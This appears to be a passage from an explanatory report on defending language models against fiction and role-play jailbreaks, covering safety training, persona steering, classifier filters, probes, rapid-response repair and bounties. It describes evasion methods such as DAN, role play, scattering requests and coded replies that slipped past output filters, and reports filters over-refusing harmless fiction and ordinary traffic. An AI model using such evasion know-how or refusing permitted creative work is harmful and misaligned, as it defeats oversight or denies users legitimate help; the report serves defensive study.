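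GPT-5's safety gains over o3 were larger, at 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method. GPT-5's failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

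Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's rules broadly agreed with the automated graders. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

With this approach, much of the difficulty lies in scoring safety accurately. If the grader misses a recipe because a character recites it, training will reward the model for writing more such scenes. Neither of OpenAI's methods has made its later models immune, as GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in the Astra tests show.

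Some researchers would rather not change which requests a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps a model's refusals but steers them towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Starting from a safer character

Another approach gives the model a responsible character before the user proposes a different one. The two main examples do this at run time, without retraining the model, but they test an idea that developers could build into training.

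The mother and principal roles that Zhou and colleagues tested worked much better with critics. On WildJailbreak, the roles alone reduced DeepSeek-V3's unsafe answers from 81.4% to 59.0%, while adding up to two rounds of criticism and revision reduced them to 3.6%. Critics who applied a list of principles got the rate down only to 32.0%. Role-playing critics also did better than principle-based critics on the other four models, leaving between 3% and 13% of answers unsafe.

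The critics probably help because they take the role of a parent or a principal when judging the finished answer, whatever role the first model was playing. They also add computing time, though Zhou and colleagues describe the delay as modest.

With critics, Qwen3-8B's average on a group of reasoning and knowledge tests fell only slightly, from 55.1 to 54.6. These tests don't involve fiction, however, and a thriller writer may well find the roles that did best in the researchers' search too strict. Those roles were mostly guardians of children and students, which the researchers explain by the idea that content safe for children is generally safe. The researchers leave open how well the roles protect the model over long conversations. When they let Qwen3-8B choose its own role for each question, it tended to pick sensible-sounding ones such as "content moderator", which protected it less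 well than "mother" did.

*The Assistant Axis* takes a more direct route to the same end. The researchers had models play 275 roles, averaged the internal states for each, and subtracted the average over all roles from the model's usual state as the Assistant. The difference gives a direction, v, that shows how close the model is to its default character. They then set a minimum, τ, for the model's position along it. If the state is h, the rule replaces it with

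h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis when v is scaled to length 1. If the minimum is 5 and a role has moved the model down to 2, the rule adds 3 units of v to bring it back to 5. If the model is already at 6, the rule changes nothing.

Without this limit, jailbreaks that assigned a harmful character succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time on three open models, while the same kinds of questions without a character got harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. The limit cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in the two models the researchers tried it on. From such high starting rates, a cut of that size would still leave harmful answers to at least a quarter of the prompts. The researchers saw no overall loss on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, but they also used those tests to pick the best setting.

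The axis also doesn't measure harm, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gives more harmful answers. Poets and pirates are far away too, and requests to write in a particular voice move the model in the same direction. A strict limit on distance from the Assistant might therefore make every character sound like a helpful consultant, and none of the four tests would detect this. The better results came from nudging models towards the Assistant, after which they usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer instead of refusing.

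### How well the training lasts

Anyone with an open-weight model's parameters can train it further, which may undo its defences. Chua and colleagues found that training on about 160 harmful examples was enough to break HARC. They suspect that HARC's narrow change to the model, which protects its other abilities, is also easier to undo.

Fine-tuning a model on harmless material can unintentionally weaken its defences against jailbreaks. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used six training methods to fine-tune small models on material such as school mathematics, then tried five jailbreaks on them, including DAN and role play. After a little training, the methods left models about equally vulnerable. With several hundred thousand tokens of training, the two most common methods made Llama 3.1 8B increasingly easy to jailbreak as its mathematics improved.

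Two other methods avoided most of this. One contrasts safe with unsafe answers during training. After 800,000 tokens, the model trained this way had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems. The other method adds an explicit instruction to misbehave to some training examples, so that the model associates the bad behaviour with the instruction. That model had an attack success rate of 9.3% and solved 73.5% of the problems.

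The choice of method matters less than these figures suggest. Averaged over all amounts of training, the six methods differed by less than two percentage points on each of the other three subjects, which is within the margin of error. The more basic danger for role-play defences is that a company adapting an open model for its own game may weaken the model's resistance to villain role-play, even if it trains on no harmful examples. The company won't find out unless it repeats the jailbreak tests afterwards.

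## Filters, monitoring and rapid repair around the model

A separate filter can still stop a harmful answer if further training has weakened a model's refusals. Against fiction framing, it matters whether the filter checks the request or the reply, because an attacker has much more freedom over the request than over the reply.

### Checking the answer

Harmful requests are harder to filter than harmful replies. An attacker can surround a request with any character or plot and leave the harmful part for the model to infer, but the reply is useless to the attacker unless it contains the actual materials, quantities and steps. Those details are just as usable when a fictional character recites them. For example, a request for a scene in which two chemists argue about their work could produce a harmless quarrel or a recipe for poison.

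A filter that checks each reply can still miss a procedure that the attacker collects in pieces over many turns. A filter that checks the whole conversation could catch this, but not if the attacker spreads the questions over several accounts. Filters can also wrongly block a thriller whose technical talk is convincing but made up. To avoid this, a filter must be able to distinguish a real chemical procedure from an invented one.

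### Filters trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic built, one for requests and one for replies. The developers start with a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. The chemical weapons version lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless.

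A language model without safety training then writes requests in each category, with harmful and harmless replies. Other steps translate and paraphrase these examples or put them inside known jailbreaks, and a model invents further attacks, some many turns long. The developers train the filters on all these examples and on ordinary harmless text. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples. The harmless categories are meant to limit over-refusal. A developer could presumably add a harmless category for crime fiction without usable detail, although the published examples concern chemistry.

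After each token the model writes, the output filter estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and it cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold. A story can therefore run normally until a character starts giving harmful detail.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a subject. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, though the total could be from about 3,200 to 7,400. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using methods that included role play and DAN.

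None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. Nine answered more than six questions at that level. The most successful attacks mostly reworded the question to look innocent, or produced very long replies that earned points from the automated grader. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

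But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so no company could have used it. The trial showed that filters can withstand a long attack, but it didn't show that they can do so while letting most harmless requests through.

The researchers also replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts against different combinations of defences. Claude with only its safety training gave harmful answers to 14% of these prompts. The input filter reduced this to 2%, and both filters together to 0.5%. In a separate test on unfamiliar jailbreaks, output filters did better than input filters, which fits the argument that a reply is harder to disguise than a prompt.

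A later version focused on chemical weapons was far more practical. For jailbreaks that used techniques absent from its training, it cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. The jailbreaks were ready-made, so the test doesn't show how well this version would work against people who adapt to it.

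### Reading the reply with the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further attacks exposed a weakness in the original design. Attackers scattered a harmful request through innocent material, or had the model reply in coded language or metaphors. An output filter without access to the request may not flag such a reply. Fiction could exploit the same weakness, for example through a character who speaks in riddles.

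These disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49.0% under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the reply. The large difference between the two suggests that attackers may find disguises that weaken the model less.

The researchers' solution was an "exchange" filter, which checks each part of the reply together with the request. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair, so they added a cheap first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the main filter. The final version replaced this first stage with a linear probe, which uses numbers the guarded model has already computed. For each token, the probe calculates

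probability of harm = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of the model's internal numbers at that token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. For one open model, this takes about 20,000 times less computation than running even a small separate filter. Training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word is less likely to trigger it.

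The probe may be well suited to role play because it runs during the reply, when Chua and colleagues found strong harm and refusal signals in DAN attacks. Cunningham and colleagues did not test whether the probe uses those signals.

If the probe's score is high enough, a second filter examines the exchange and the system combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the filter. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone. This table compares the four designs:

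| System | Cost relative to the original pair | Serious attacks found per million prompts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange filters | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange filter | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as serious here if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. People spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one serious attack. It took 30 hours to find and did not get the model to answer all eight questions.

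The evidence that the final system costs less is much stronger than the evidence that it is more secure. Attackers found 13 serious attacks on the original pair in 695,000 prompts and one on the final system in 198,000. If the two systems were equally hard to break, a result at least this favourable to the final system would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

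All these trials concerned weapons capable of mass casualties, so they provide little evidence about stories that contain instructions for fraud. A developer would need different rules and new training data to handle those.

### Whether a filter must match the model

Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their warning about filters that can't read encoded text is part of this argument. They expected weaker filters to miss more as models learned subtler ways to hide information in their replies.

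Taken literally, the requirement is too strict. The final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a filter based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The filter only has to recognize one class of harmful content, while Sonnet has to handle every kind of request. A filter can also block text it can't interpret, and Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to block attempts to set up a code. Blocking strange encodings is reasonable because few people need them, but it would be unreasonable to treat stories the same way, since many people want them.

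The evidence better supports a weaker version of the argument. When Sharma and colleagues compared filters of five sizes, the larger ones caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. The coded replies got past the original output filter because it couldn't see the request that explained them, so context can matter as much as ability. The probe avoids part of the problem by using the guarded model's internal state. If the model has interpreted a disguised request correctly, that state may contain evidence of this that a very simple probe can use.

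A more capable safeguard does not guarantee success either. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had worked on Minerva, an Italian model with only 7 billion parameters. GPT-5 recognized 65.9% as attempted jailbreaks, and 78.0% when the researchers also gave it their classification of attack types. It missed 18 of the 91 both times.

GPT-5 was much worse at naming the technique. Given the conversation up to the model's last reply, it identified on average 22% of the broad families present, or 26% with the classification. This makes it hard to build a filter that treats fiction differently from, say, claims of administrator rights. Techniques are hard to identify partly because attackers often reveal their purpose gradually.

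Role play and fiction were the most common family of techniques, appearing in 51% of the study's conversations. They succeeded in 15.1% of the conversations that used them, compared with 11.0% for claims of special privileges and 6.4% for requests without any technique. The gap between fiction and privilege claims is small enough to be due to chance, and many conversations count in more than one family, so these figures don't show that fiction works better than direct jailbreaks.

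The detection test also included no harmless conversations. A detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%.

### False alarms and fiction writers

When attacks are rare, most of the conversations a filter flags can be harmless even if the filter is very accurate. Let a be the share of conversations that are attacks, t the share of attacks the filter catches, and f the share of harmless conversations it flags by mistake. Then

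share of flags that are real attacks = at / (at + (1 − a)f).

Suppose a filter screens a million chatbot conversations, of which 100 are attacks. It catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless conversations. The 0.05% is close to the refusal rate of Anthropic's 2026 system, and the other numbers are invented. The filter therefore stops 95 attacks and about 500 harmless conversations, so only 16% of its flags are correct.

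False alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly across innocent users. Suppose 20,000 of the conversations are about crime fiction and account for half of the false alarms. Then the filter interrupts 250 of them, or 1.25%, while the rate for other conversations is below 0.03%. A novelist who has 200 such conversations while writing a book has about a 92% chance of at least one interruption, if interruptions are independent. At the overall rate of 0.05%, the chance would be less than 10%.

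A developer who reports only the average false alarm rate for all traffic would miss a higher rate for fiction that resembles an attack, such as crime novels and war games. Measuring false alarms separately for each kind of fiction would be more informative.

The consequences of a flag also depend on what the system does next. In Anthropic's 2026 system, the probe flags about 5.5% of traffic, but a flag only sends the exchange to the second filter, and the user usually notices nothing. A developer can therefore tolerate many mistaken flags at that stage.

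### Learning from one attack

Developers can also accept that some attacks will succeed and try to fix each weakness before many others use it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a filter could learn from one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. They had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful goals, and then trained an input filter on the imitations and on harmless requests.

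The success rate fell by an average of 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for altered versions. If 50 out of 100 altered attacks had worked before, about three would still have worked afterwards. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was 1.3% when the researchers trained the filter on the full set of imitations, compared with about 12% when they trained it only on repeated copies of the original examples.

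This addresses the vulnerability of OpenAI's November 2023 safeguard to slight rewording. Peng and colleagues also tried automatically written rules that match text patterns. These worked well on the original kinds of attack but lost more of their effect on altered ones.

None of the six kinds of attack was simply a story or a game, but the closest hides a request inside another writing task. The filter was trained on requests placed in tables and computer code, then tested on requests placed in a paragraph for the model to complete. This test resembles moving a request to a new frame, though an invented world that develops over an hour could differ much more from the training examples.

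The filter barely increased refusals of harmless requests. But the researchers measured this on an existing collection of ChatGPT conversations already cleaned of inappropriate content, so it may contain little of the violent or criminal fiction most likely to cause false alarms.

Rapid repair can begin only after the developer notices an attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can identify harmful replies after sending them, and they recommend monitoring and bounties to find new jailbreaks sooner. They warn that repair isn't enough when a single answer could cause serious harm. Repair is more useful against an attacker who needs the jailbreak to keep working for weeks.

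Anthropic made such a repair after the June 2026 jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, though the jailbreak used no fiction. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it took the company under three weeks to train a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also flags harmless programming work more often. Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

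The company makes its filters deliberately cautious so that a jailbreak that only slightly weakens a filter may still release nothing dangerous. It calls this caution a safety margin. A wider margin would interrupt novelists more often, even if the filter never mistook a story for a real plan.

### Bounties and severity

Anthropic's bounties partly avoid the problem OpenAI raised with Amadon, that jailbreaks aren't separate bugs, because they pay for a universal jailbreak whatever story or trick produces it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours on a bounty without finding one. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Another partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques with harmful cybersecurity requests, one request at a time, and none worked.

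Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for deciding which reports of computer security jailbreaks need the fastest response. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Assessors can raise the rating if the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability that will take long to patch. Role play could be such an ability, although Anthropic doesn't use it as an example.

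### One model with two sets of safeguards

A professional frame relies on the chatbot believing a claim about the user, such as that the work is an authorized security exercise. A filter cannot verify this claim from the text. Anthropic currently checks it outside the conversation.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) announces two versions of the same model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards for computer security and biology. Organizations doing useful work in computer security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Because a real security firm can verify its identity once this way, there is a weaker case for Fable to accept a user's unverified claim to work for one.

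The arrangement began with Fable 5 in June. When that model's filters detected a request about computer security, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the system told the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A false alarm is less annoying when the user still gets an answer, so a developer can set the filters more cautiously. But the fallback model needs good defences of its own. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's commentary on Fable 5.1, reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model.

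The safeguards also hurt performance on harmless work. According to paddo, they lowered Fable 5.1's score on a programming benchmark by about five points, on tasks unrelated to computer security. Anthropic has since narrowed some restrictions and says that Fable 5.1 allows some searches for software vulnerabilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners.

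With Fable 5, Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says it uses the records only for safety, logs all human access to them and deletes them after 30 days in almost all cases. The records can help the company detect attacks spread over many requests and find false alarms, but everyone who uses the model loses some privacy.

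The verification programmes cover computer security and the life sciences. A novelist who wants a realistic laboratory scene has no comparable way to prove an innocent purpose, and has to rely on the general filters to classify the scene as fiction.
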